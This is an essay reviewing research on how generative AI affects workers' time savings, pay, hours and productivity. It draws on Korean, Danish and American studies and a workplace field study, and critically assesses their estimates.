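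Burda and colleagues also recalculated American productivity per hour of actual work for the period from late 2006 to early 2010, when unemployment rose by six points. Productivity growth was 6.3 percent before they adjusted for idle time and between 8.6 and 10.5 percent afterwards. This adjustment looks far too large. Idle time does distort the official figures, but a small change in the idle share moves productivity by only about the same amount. By their highest estimate, six points of unemployment add about 0.6 points to the idle share, which would raise productivity growth to about 7 percent.

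### Salaries, quotas and the incentive to produce more

Suppose an insurance clerk has to process 100 claims a week, and AI cuts the time per claim from 24 minutes to 23, which saves 100 minutes a week. On a fixed salary, the clerk earns nothing extra for using that time to process four more claims, and may end up worse off if the manager then raises the quota. If the clerk were paid $10 a claim, those four claims would bring in $40, and the clerk would have to decide whether the money was worth more than 100 minutes of rest.

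Suh and colleagues tested whether the link between saved time and output is stronger for people with more to gain. The table shows how many more points of output each group reported per point of time saved than the other group did.

| Comparison | Difference in output per point of time saved |
|---|---|
| Self-employed and employees | +1.05 |
| Professionals and office workers | +0.68 |
| Ages 15–29 and ages 50–64 | +0.58 |
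| Heavier and lighter users of AI | +0.49 |
| Workers whose hours respond more and less to pay | −0.77 |

The result for the self-employed is expected, since they keep what they earn from extra work. But these results are differences between groups. For the reference group, female office employees in manufacturing aged 50 to 64 with a high-school education or less, among other traits, each point saved went with 0.78 points less output. This estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.59. An otherwise identical self-employed person would gain only 0.27 points, well short of the one point that full reuse would produce.

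The last row contradicts the model. Suh and Oh attribute idling to workers whose hours respond little to pay, so workers whose hours respond more should turn more of the saved time into output, but they turned less. The paper also reports 32 such comparisons, of which seven were significant at the 10 percent level, and about three would be significant by chance alone. The case for better incentives therefore rests more on ordinary economic reasoning than on this regression.

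Paying for results may not be enough if AI reduces the reward for extra effort. Suh and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which generative AI helped professional illustrators produce better work in a given time but made further effort less worthwhile. Many stopped sooner, and some handed in worse pictures than they would have without AI. Rewarding AI use itself can also backfire. In a study by Gong and colleagues, employees with high usage targets sent the AI questions that had little to do with their work.

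Often a worker cannot turn saved time into output at all. If an analyst finishes a report on Tuesday but the committee that approves it meets on Friday, the report comes out no sooner. Similarly, faster coding did not lead to a matching rise in software releases. Suh and colleagues therefore recommend that firms redesign whole processes instead of adding AI to single steps. For standardised work such as bookkeeping, they suggest that AI do most of the task while people set goals, check results and handle exceptions. They also want firms to decide in advance how to use the freed hours, for example on new customers, further analysis or training junior staff.

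Firms have had little reason to do this so far. Oh told Asia Business Daily that the time saved, an hour and a half a week, was still too small to change company policies, but that it would become an important issue if it grew to five or ten hours. Managers would also find it hard to reassign time saved in short intervals across the week, even if workers reported it honestly.

Industry and firm data, which do not depend on workers' own reports of their output, show no clear productivity gain in Korea either. Suh and colleagues compared AI use by industry with growth in labour productivity relative to its earlier trend, and found a correlation of −0.10 for the three years after ChatGPT's release. Nam, another economist at the Bank of Korea, found no statistically significant effect on productivity in Korean firms up to five years after they adopted AI. Those firms increased their research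 spending and entered new lines of business faster at first, but the difference faded within two to three years, which may be one reason for the weak results. A five-year follow-up has to include AI from before ChatGPT, so Nam's finding is better evidence of how slowly firms adapt than of the effects of chatbots.

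## Danish workers matched to payroll records

The Korean survey relied on workers' own reports of how AI changed their work, but Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, checked some of what Danish workers reported against payroll records. AI users said they saved an average of 3.0 percent of their working hours, yet by the end of 2024 neither their pay nor their recorded hours had changed relative to those of similar non-users. Most users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, whereas the Korean results suggest it became idle time. The payroll records do not cover output, and pay and hours could have stayed the same whether output rose by 3 percent or not at all.

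### The surveys and the payroll records

In late 2023 and again in late 2024, Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers to take a survey, using a digital mailbox that can reach every resident. The workers came from 11 occupations where chatbots can save time on typical tasks: accountants, customer support staff, financial advisers, HR staff, IT support staff, journalists, lawyers and other legal professionals, marketing staff, office clerks, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 people from 7,000 workplaces completed the 2024 survey, and 60 percent of them had used a chatbot for work.

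Fewer than one in four of the people invited completed the survey, and keen AI users may have been more likely to answer. In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard tested for this by randomly varying the lottery prize for taking part from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. The largest prize raised the response rate from 20 to 23 percent, while the share of respondents who had used ChatGPT for work changed by only about two percentage points. This is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about the many people who would not answer for any of these prizes.

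The Danish tax authorities compile monthly records of every employee's pay, hours and occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard linked these records to the survey answers and compared users with non-users of similar age and experience in the same occupation, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022:

effect = change in users' pay − change in non-users' pay

Users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9 percent more than comparable non-users, and other users earned about 4 percent more. Both gaps existed before ChatGPT, so comparing pay levels alone would be misleading.

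| Outcome, up to December 2024 | Estimated effect | Effects outside the 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Users' pay, yearly estimates | about zero | more than 2% |
| Users' pay, monthly estimates | about zero | more than 3% |
| Users' recorded hours | about zero | more than 2% |
| Total hours at workplaces that encourage AI | about zero | more than 2% |
| Share of staff aged 22–25 at those workplaces | about zero | more than a third of a point |

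Pay did not change measurably, even for people who used chatbots daily or saved more than an hour on each day of use. No occupation showed a significant effect either, though the confidence intervals for individual occupations are wide. Users' hours did not rise, whereas hours seem to have risen in American occupations exposed to AI.

Users were more likely to have switched occupation, which is the one clear change in the records. The pay of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than that of other Danish employees, but too few switched to move the average. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots may help people enter new occupations. Another possible explanation is that newcomers find chatbots more useful than experienced colleagues do.

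### How much of the saved time reached pay

The 3.0 percent combines two answers, one about how often people use chatbots and one about how much time they save on the days they do:

share of hours saved = minutes saved per day of use ÷ 480 × share of workdays with use

The economists counted "between 15 minutes and an hour" as 37.5 minutes, so a weekly user who gave that answer saves 37.5/480 × 1/5, or 1.6 percent, of working time. A daily user who saves more than an hour, which they counted as 90 minutes, saves 18.8 percent. Average savings ranged from 0.7 percent for teachers to 6.1 percent for marketing staff.

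American users reported saving 5.4 percent in the same month, even though the American survey also covers occupations where AI is less useful. The American figure is probably higher partly because it includes only people who used AI in the previous week, while the Danish figure includes everyone who has ever used a chatbot for work.

Only about 3 to 7 percent of the time savings reached workers' pay, according to the 2025 version. A user who saved 3 percent of their hours would therefore earn about 0.1 to 0.2 percent more. This estimate comes from workers' own reports, not the payroll records. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether AI had changed their earnings and by how much, then compared the answers with the time each worker reported saving. About 97 percent of users reported no change in earnings.

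The payroll records are too imprecise to confirm such a small effect, and the economists advise caution about the exact share. But the records rule out an average pay rise above 2 percent, so at most about two-thirds of the 3 percent saving can have gone into higher pay.

Several things may explain why so little of it did. An employer who does not know that a worker uses AI, or does not approve, has little reason to reward it. Some workers may also accept the same pay in return for an easier job. Rigid pay scales are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because software developers, who mostly negotiate their own pay, did no better than teachers, whose pay is set centrally.

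### What users do with saved time

| Use of saved time | Share of users who save time |
|---|---|
| Other tasks | 85% |
| More of the same task | 29% |
| More breaks | 7% |
| More leisure | 6% |

These are shares of people, not of hours, and they add up to more than 100 percent because respondents could choose several answers. Someone who spends 50 minutes of a saved hour on breaks and 10 minutes on filing could tick both "other tasks" and "more breaks". Respondents also reported what they "expect" to do if AI saves time on a task, rather than what they had done. The answers are good evidence that most users intend to keep working, but they do not show how much of the saved time they would spend working.

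Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. In the 2025 version, 17 percent of users said chatbots had increased their workload, and most of them had taken on new kinds of tasks. About 42 percent of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content or ideas, 35 percent involved checking AI's work or ensuring its use was ethical and legal, and 26 percent involved fitting AI into existing ways of working. For example, legal professionals wrote rules for using AI, and developers adapted coding assistants to their projects.

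AI can also create work for people who do not use it. About 10 percent of the teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new tasks, largely monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI. A school may therefore save time on lesson plans but spend some of it checking homework, without teaching students any more. The survey did not ask how long the new tasks take, so the net saving may be lower than the reported 3.0 percent.

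### Why employers' encouragement matters

About 43 percent of workers said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots, and 6 percent said their employer banned chatbots. Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use saved more time, mainly because they used chatbots more often.

| Users' average | With encouragement | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on a day of use | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Share of workdays with use | 37% | 23% |
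| Share of all working hours saved | 3.6% | 2.2% |

The last row is slightly higher than the product of the first two because frequent users also save more per day. If users without encouragement used chatbots as often as encouraged users, their saving would rise from 2.2 to about 3.0 percent, which would close more than half of the gap.

Encouragement may also make the saved time easier to use, because a manager who knows a task has become faster can assign more work or change the deadline for the next step. Encouraged users were about three percentage points more likely to say they would do more of the same task, and a larger share of their time savings was reflected in their pay.

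Employers did not encourage workers at random, though, and some may have encouraged AI use because it suited the work especially well. The results changed little when Humlum and Vestergaard adjusted for the firm's characteristics and the worker's mix of tasks. They also replaced each worker's answer about encouragement with colleagues' answers, so that a worker's optimism about AI could not affect both the measure of encouragement and the outcome.

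By this measure, encouragement still greatly increased how often people used chatbots. But its effect on the share of users who saved any time fell from 10 percentage points to 5 and was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that encouragement increases use is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes each use more valuable.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot trial

Records of workers' computer use are a useful check on their own estimates of saved time. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI tool built into Microsoft's programs for e-mail, meetings and documents. Microsoft's software logs recorded how all the workers used those programs for six months.

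Workers who received Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on e-mail than the others. This average includes people who rarely or never opened the tool. For those who used it in at least half of the weeks, the estimated fall was 3.6 hours, or 31 percent of the 11.7 hours that workers had spent on e-mail before the trial. The second figure comes from dividing the first by the share of workers whom the offer turned into regular users, which must have been about 36 percent:

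1.3 hours ÷ 0.36 ≈ 3.6 hours

The division assumes that only regular users saved time, so 3.6 hours is too high if occasional users also saved some. The 1.3-hour figure does not depend on this assumption. It equals about 3 percent of a 40-hour week, close to what Danish users reported. The match is only rough, because the trial figure covers e-mail alone and workers may have spent some of that time reading Copilot's summaries elsewhere instead.

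Time in meetings did not change, although people used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, suggest that people may have moved more work, such as brainstorming, into meetings because the meetings had improved. The study also found suggestive evidence that regular users finished documents 5 to 25 percent faster. They wrote only slightly more documents, and the increase was not statistically significant.

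The trial therefore confirms that AI can save time on a task that people can change on their own, but it is weaker evidence that they fill the time with new work. Dillon and colleagues found no sign that workers had taken on new responsibilities, but a visit to a client and a long coffee break look the same in logs from office software. Users also gained four hours a week of extended time for concentrated work, because they dealt with e-mail in fewer, longer sessions, though the logs do not show what they achieved in those hours.

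Workers with access to Copilot used it in 6 percent of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and in 75 percent at the firm with the highest. A worker's firm predicted usage better than industry or earlier work habits did. This fits the Danish evidence on encouragement, although the researchers could not observe how managers at each firm treated the tool.

### What stable pay and hours say about output

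The Danish data on firms' finances ended in 2022, so Humlum and Vestergaard could not measure output after ChatGPT's release. If a salaried employee saves 3 percent of her week, she might produce 3.1 percent more, spend the time on tasks that add no output, idle or go home early. Her recorded hours and pay could be the same in each case.

Employers pass on much less of a productivity gain to workers than the simplest model of a competitive labour market predicts. In that model, pay equals the value of what a worker produces, so a gain that workers achieve on their own appears in full in their pay, and stable pay would be good evidence against an average output gain above 2 percent. The 2025 version cites a Swedish study by Balke and Lamadon, which found that about 26 percent of a change in a worker's own productivity reaches pay, compared with 10 percent of a change in the firm's productivity.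 At those rates, a 3.1 percent gain in output would raise pay by 0.3 to 0.8 percent, which is too little for the Danish study to detect.

Even a large productivity gain could be hard to detect in pay records. Some workplace experiments found that AI raised productivity by 15 percent or more. At the Swedish rates, a 15 percent gain would raise pay by 1.5 to 3.9 percent, and the bottom of that range is within the Danish interval. The modest time savings are better evidence against gains of that size than the pay records are.

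The hours result is more useful for interpreting official productivity figures. Recorded hours did not fall, so any gain in these workers' measured productivity from AI must have come from higher output.

### Later evidence from Danish firms

Data up to late 2025 support the finding on pay but cast doubt on the finding that employment did not change. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, followed firms that first reported using AI in 2023. It estimated each firm's earlier employment trend and compared how far employment at adopters and non-adopters departed from that trend. Relative to non-adopters, adopters' employment was about 6 percent below trend after two years and 11 percent below by late 2025. Wages did not respond to adoption.

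The whole shortfall came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees, where employment was about 15 percent below trend. These firms hired fewer people but did not lay off more. Across all adopters, employment fell about 25 percent below trend in occupations exposed to AI and 7 percent below trend in others.

Longer follow-up probably explains only part of the difference from the earlier study, since the gap was already about 6 percent after two years. The adopters in the central bank's study also started in 2023, while some of the workplaces that encouraged chatbots in late 2024 may have only just begun. Humlum and Vestergaard's survey probably gave more weight to large workplaces, where the central bank economists found no effect.

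The time savings that workers reported in 2024 are too small to explain the shortfall. If every employee saved 3 percent of their hours, a firm could do the same work with about 3 percent fewer people, not 11 or 15 percent fewer. Savings may have grown much larger by late 2025, or firms may have automated whole tasks. Some firms may also have adopted AI as part of wider cost-cutting that would have reduced hiring anyway. Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall, and about half of the adopters said that AI had not yet been profitable.

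Slower hiring raises a firm's output per hour only if the firm maintains its output, and employment records do not measure output. According to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), the central bank found no clear effect on total Danish employment. Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the bank, said this suggested that people who might have joined these firms had found jobs elsewhere. If so, total hours would be about the same, and national productivity would rise only if those people's output in their new jobs exceeded any output the firms lost by not hiring them.

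## Working hours in AI-exposed American occupations

American time diaries suggest that people in occupations exposed to AI have been working longer, whereas Danish payroll records show no change in the hours of chatbot users. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, studied about 124,000 American diaries from 2004 to 2023. They compared occupations at the 75th percentile of AI exposure with those at the 25th, and estimated that the more exposed group's weekly hours rose by 3.75 relative to the other group's after ChatGPT's release. Over the whole period, the estimated difference was 2.25 hours a week, and about half that when they compared each occupation with itself over time. The evidence that AI caused the longer hours is weak, and the ChatGPT estimate is too large to take at face value.

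### How the exposure scores work

Jiang and colleagues used diaries from people aged 16 to 65. They left out the armed forces, full-time students under 25 and the technology industry, to study workers who use AI rather than those who invent it. They kept unemployed people in the sample, classified by their most recent occupation.

For the long period, the economists built exposure scores from patents. They took the most cited 1 percent of AI patents in each year, about 9,000 in all, and had a language model, GPT-4o mini, rate from 1 to 10 how closely each patent matched the tasks of each occupation. For example, the model gave retail salespeople a 7 for a 2005 patent on recommending related products, and office clerks a 7 for a 2023 Google patent on AI-written search summaries. For each year, the economists added up five years of ratings and ranked the occupations from 1 to 100. Electrical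 engineers and management analysts came near the top, and dancers, barbers and meat packers near the bottom.

Many of these patents have little to do with AI as people now use the term. Influential examples include Microsoft's auto-completion, Apple's multi-touch gestures and a doorbell system, so the long-run estimates are largely about computing in general. For the ChatGPT comparison, the economists used a different score, by Eisfeldt and colleagues, based on the share of an occupation's tasks that ChatGPT could speed up.

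### The estimates

The table shows the difference in weekly hours for a move from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure, with intervals calculated from the published t-statistics.

| Comparison | Diaries | Work | 95 percent interval | Leisure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after ChatGPT, 2022–2023 | 8,148 | +3.75 | 0.9 to 6.6 | −3.85 |
| Between occupations, 2004–2023 | 124,059 | +2.25 | 1.0 to 3.5 | −1.55 |
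| Within occupations, 2004–2023 | 124,059 | +1.15 | 0.3 to 2.0 | −0.95 |

The top row compares changes:

effect = change in hours in more exposed occupations − change in hours in less exposed occupations

The estimate is 0.075 hours per percentile, and 50 percentiles make 3.75 hours, or 11 percent of the average of 35.2 hours.

The middle row mostly compares different kinds of work, such as engineering and hairdressing, which differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI. The bottom row avoids this problem by tracking how hours within an occupation changed as its rank changed. But an occupation rarely climbs 50 places. A climb of ten places would be associated with about 14 more minutes of work a week.

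Some press reports give other figures. Emory Business' *Artificial Intelligence and the Extended Workday* (2025) puts the increase at 3.5 hours a week for someone who moves to a job with high AI exposure. That number probably comes from an earlier draft. Each person's diary covers only one day, so the diaries cannot show what happens when someone changes jobs.

### Whether the extra work displaced leisure or housework

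Jiang and colleagues count home production (housework, shopping, gardening and care of other adults) and childcare as two categories separate from leisure. Their leisure category includes eating, sleeping and personal care beyond seven hours a day, which time-use researchers usually count separately from leisure. The next table breaks down the within-occupation estimate.

| Activity | Change in weekly hours |
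|---|---|
| Market work | +1.15 |
| Television, games and other screen leisure | −0.05 |
| Relaxing, music, travel | −0.25 |
| Socialising | −0.20 |
| Hobbies, reading, sport | +0.05 |
| Eating, sleep and personal care beyond seven hours a day | −0.50 |
| Home production | −0.25 |
| Childcare | +0.20 |
| Civic and religious activities | +0.20 |

The entries do not add up to zero because of rounding and because the table omits small categories and activities such as commuting. Neither change in unpaid work is statistically significant, so the extra work seems to have come mainly out of leisure, which the study defines broadly enough to include eating, sleeping and washing. These personal care activities fell by about 30 minutes a week, and leisure as usually defined fell by about 27.

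The economists emphasise that the lost leisure was away from screens. Screen time did not rise but became a larger share of a smaller total, which they describe as workers shifting their leisure towards screens. Blank and colleagues found more leisure browsing among households that took up ChatGPT, which could be true without a rise in total screen time if people browsed instead of watching television.

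The published results for the ChatGPT comparison do not report housework separately. But work rose by 3.75 hours and leisure fell by 3.85 hours, so the total time spent on all other activities barely changed.

A spouse's working hours may limit how far people can extend their own working week. Among people whose spouses worked the longest hours, higher AI exposure was associated with 2.2 fewer hours of work, although this estimate is only weakly significant. Among those whose spouses worked less, it was associated with about two more hours. This pattern would make sense if one partner has to be free for the children when the other works late.

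### Income and substitution effects

Economic theory does not predict whether a more productive worker will work more or less. Suppose a freelance translator earns $25 an hour and works 40 hours a week for $1,000. AI then lets her translate 10 percent more in an hour, and her hourly earnings rise to $27.50. She now gives up more pay for each hour she takes off, which is a reason to work longer (the substitution effect). But she can also earn her old $1,000 in a little over 36 hours, and since she is better off she may want more free time (the income effect). Either effect can be larger.

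If all translators become faster and the price per page drops by the same proportion, a translator who earned $25 an hour still earns $25 an hour. Her customers get the whole gain. Because her hourly pay is unchanged, neither the income effect nor the substitution effect changes her hours.

Jiang and colleagues adapt a model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in which an employer pays a fixed sum plus a share of output. The worker's effort, which they treat as hours of work, is

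effort = γ ÷ [k × (1 + k × r × σ²)]

Here γ is productivity, k is how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the amount of luck in measured output. A cautious worker dislikes pay that depends on luck, so an employer who cannot tell effort from luck ties little of the pay to output. If k, r, γ and σ² all equal 1, effort is 0.5. If better monitoring cuts σ² to 0.5, the employer can reward output more strongly, and effort rises by a third to 0.67. (Solving the model in full gives σ²/γ² in place of σ², which makes effort respond more strongly to productivity but does not change any of the directions.)

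This version has no income effect. The economists add one by letting workers value leisure more when they are better off. Its strength depends on workers' bargaining power. Workers who can demand a large part of the gain from AI become richer and take some of it as free time. Otherwise, little offsets the push toward longer hours from higher productivity and better monitoring.

In the model, people can work longer even when the gain goes to someone else, because an employer can reduce the fixed part of pay and increase the part that depends on output. An extra hour then pays more, even though the worker is no better off overall. This explanation fits commissions and bonuses better than a flat salary, where longer hours would have to come from deadlines, fear of losing the job or hope of promotion.

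### Evidence on productivity, monitoring and bargaining power

To test whether people work longer where AI makes them more productive, the economists had the language model label each patent as a complement to an occupation's tasks, a substitute for them, or neither. It labeled 77 percent of the patent-occupation pairs as complements. Some occupations, such as bank tellers, ranked high on exposure but low on complementarity. A move from the 25th to the 75th percentile of complementarity was associated with 2.8 more hours of work and about 18 percent higher hourly wages. Within occupations, these differences shrink to 1.3 hours and about 2 percent. Most of the wage gap therefore exists because high-complementarity occupations, such as engineering, pay well anyway. The remaining 2 percent is consistent with higher productivity but is small for two decades of technical change.

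The evidence on monitoring comes from occupations that people can do from home. Economists used a language model to score how much AI could help employers direct, evaluate and discipline workers in each occupation, and compared working hours before and after the pandemic began in 2020. Employees in higher-scoring occupations increased their working time by 2.2 hours a week relative to employees in the others. The scores don't measure whether employers installed monitoring software, and the pandemic changed these jobs in many other ways.

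Self-employed people have no employer to watch them, so if monitoring is the cause, their hours should not respond. Jiang and colleagues' test of this is almost uninformative, because it uses only 644 diaries and the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 20 fewer hours a week to 20 more. Their August 2025 draft described the lack of an effect on this group as an "effective placebo test", but that claim no longer appears in the introduction of the December draft.

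**Bargaining power.** The increase in hours was smaller where workers had more choice of employer. In most occupations and states, a move from the 25th to the 75th percentile of complementarity went with 2.05 more hours of work. In the quarter with the most vacancies for each employed worker, the figure was 2.9 hours lower:

2.05 − 2.90 = −0.85 hours

People there worked slightly less, as one would expect if the income effect was stronger. A second measure, based on how much a few firms dominate hiring, gives a smaller difference of 0.75 hours that is only weakly significant. The increase also largely disappeared in industries where a few firms dominate sales, perhaps because such firms have more profit to share. These comparisons are the best support for the theory because general trends in office work would not obviously produce them, but they still depend on patents as a measure of AI.

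The economists also looked at reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers from 1 to 5. Higher exposure went with ratings that were 0.026 points lower overall and 0.025 points lower for work-life balance. These differences are tiny compared with the average rating of about 3.5, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has made these workers' lives easier.

### Whether ChatGPT can explain 3.75 hours

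The survey does not ask about AI, so no one can tell which respondents used it. Bick and colleagues found that at least half of workers use AI in only 40 percent of occupations, and that estimate is from well after 2023. Suppose that in 2023 the share of users was 20 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupations. If only users lengthened their week, each of them must have added about 19 hours:

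3.75 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 19

Colleagues and competitors of users may have worked longer too, but hardly by enough to make such a number believable.

The national totals raise the same doubt. If ChatGPT had no effect on the least exposed occupations, an occupation in the middle of the ranking would also have gained about 3.75 hours, or 11 percent, in one year. That increase would have added about six percentage points to US output growth, but labour as a whole contributed about one point a year between 2021 and 2024. Alternatively, hours fell in the less exposed occupations, a decline that would have little to do with ChatGPT.

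Chance could account for part of the estimate. The economists multiply each one-day diary by seven, so the same person counts as working zero hours a week if interviewed about a day off and 59.5 if interviewed about an 8.5-hour Tuesday. With about 8,000 diaries spread over hundreds of occupations, the estimate depends partly on who happened to be interviewed about which day. The bottom of the interval, 0.9 hours, is much more plausible than the middle.

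The people interviewed in 2023 were also different from those interviewed in 2022. Adjusting for age, education, family and other traits helps, but cannot remove every difference between the two groups. Because the sample includes unemployed people, a fall in joblessness in exposed occupations would look like a longer working week. Excluding the unemployed hardly changes the long-run estimate, but the economists do not report the same check for the ChatGPT estimate. They also do not report the same comparison for earlier pairs of years, such as 2021 and 2022, which would show whether gaps of this size appear without a new technology.

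Remote work was changing at the same time. People may record a day at the office as one block of work, but list the laundry and the school run separately when they work from home. A return to the office could therefore add recorded hours without anyone working more. Jiang and colleagues adjusted for changes by industry and by state, but those adjustments would miss differences within a firm, such as an insurer calling its analysts back to the office but not its sales agents. Changes in remote work can also be uneven across groups, as in 2024, when men were 5 percent less likely than a year earlier to work from home while the figure for women was flat. Sarah Flood of the University of Minnesota suggested in Marketplace's *Americans are spending more time at home, BLS report shows* (2025) that technology and finance firms might be bringing staff back. Working from home is still common enough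 for this to matter. In 2025, 35 percent of employed people did at least some of their work at home on the days they worked, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

The Danish payroll records, which cover actual chatbot users, rule out an average rise in recorded hours of more than 2 percent. They would miss unpaid evening work, but an 11 percent increase made up entirely of such work is unlikely.

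### Later American data

The diaries for 2024 and 2025 could be used to test whether ChatGPT added working hours in its first year. If it did, the gap in hours between more and less exposed occupations should have widened since, because AI use at work grew quickly after 2023. There appears to be no published replication with these diaries yet.

Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found contrary evidence in a different survey, the Current Population Survey. They compared the six months from October 2022 with the six months from October 2024, and found that larger increases in an occupation's exposure to AI were associated with shorter hours in people's main jobs, lower employment and higher unemployment. They measured exposure by asking language models what share of each task AI could do at five stages of its development. For customer service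 representatives, the estimated share rose from about 50 percent with early chatbots to over 80 percent with later systems.

Both results may be right for their own periods. Workers might have put in extra hours in 2023 and lost hours by early 2025 as employers cut back. The samples also differ, because Jiang and colleagues left out the technology industry, where many of the later layoffs took place. Neither study observed AI use, so the shorter hours that Dominski and Lee found could come from a slowdown in hiring for office jobs rather than from AI. With one study on each side, the direction of AI's effect on American hours is unsettled.

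### A field study of workers who took on more

Researchers who watch people at work can see things that a diary misses. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the Haas School of Business at Berkeley spent eight months in 2025 studying an American technology company with about 200 employees, which paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. They concluded in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026) that employees worked faster, took on more kinds of tasks and spread their work over more of the day.

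The researchers observed the office two days a week, followed internal messages and held more than 40 interviews. In the full article, reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, they describe product managers and designers who began to write code. Engineers then had to check and finish their colleagues' half-working programs, often through informal, unplanned requests. People also sent prompts over lunch or just before leaving their desks, and kept several AI tasks running at once. One engineer, who had expected to save time, said, "You just work the same amount or even more."

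In an interview with Laura Counts of the business school, Ye said she was most surprised that people spoke of momentum while they were prompting but, looking back on the day, felt busier and less able to switch off.

The study shows in detail how saved time can turn into more work, which the diary estimates cannot do, but it does not show how common this is. The researchers published no count of hours and had no comparison group, and staff at a small technology company may be unusually keen to experiment. Jiang and colleagues excluded companies of this kind, so the two studies do not directly confirm each other.

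Ranganathan and Ye saw nearly the opposite of the idling that Suh and Oh inferred in Korea. If an employee writes prompts during a break, on-the-job leisure falls but paid hours stay the same. Any extra output then raises measured productivity, even if the employee gets no more done per hour of actual work.

### What longer hours do to output per hour and GDP

Suppose a worker makes 40 units in a 40-hour week and then starts to work 42 hours.

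| What happens | Units | Recorded hours | Change in output | Change in measured productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra hours are as productive as the rest | 42 | 42 | +5% | none |
| AI also makes every hour 5% more productive | 44.1 | 42 | +10.3% | +5% |
| Extra hours are half as productive | 41 | 42 | +2.5% | −2.4% |
| Extra hours are as productive but go unrecorded | 42 | 40 | +5% | +5% |

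Longer hours alone raise GDP but not output per hour. If people are tired in the evening, or spend the extra time repairing a colleague's code, output per hour falls while GDP still grows a little. A salaried worker who answers messages at night may not count that time as work when a survey asks about hours. Statisticians would then record the output from this unpaid overtime as a productivity gain.

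Jiang and colleagues report that firms with more exposed workforces had higher profits and labour productivity, but they measured productivity as sales per employee. In the first row of the table, sales per employee rise by 5 percent although output per hour does not. Their result therefore cannot show whether productivity rose because employees had better tools or because they worked longer days.

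The within-occupation increase of 1.15 hours a week is worth roughly $32 at the sample's average wage of about $28 an hour. GDP would rise by about that much for each worker if pay reflects output and the extra time is paid. Extended GDP would rise by nearly the same amount, because unpaid work hardly changed. Neither measure subtracts the value of the lost sleep and leisure.
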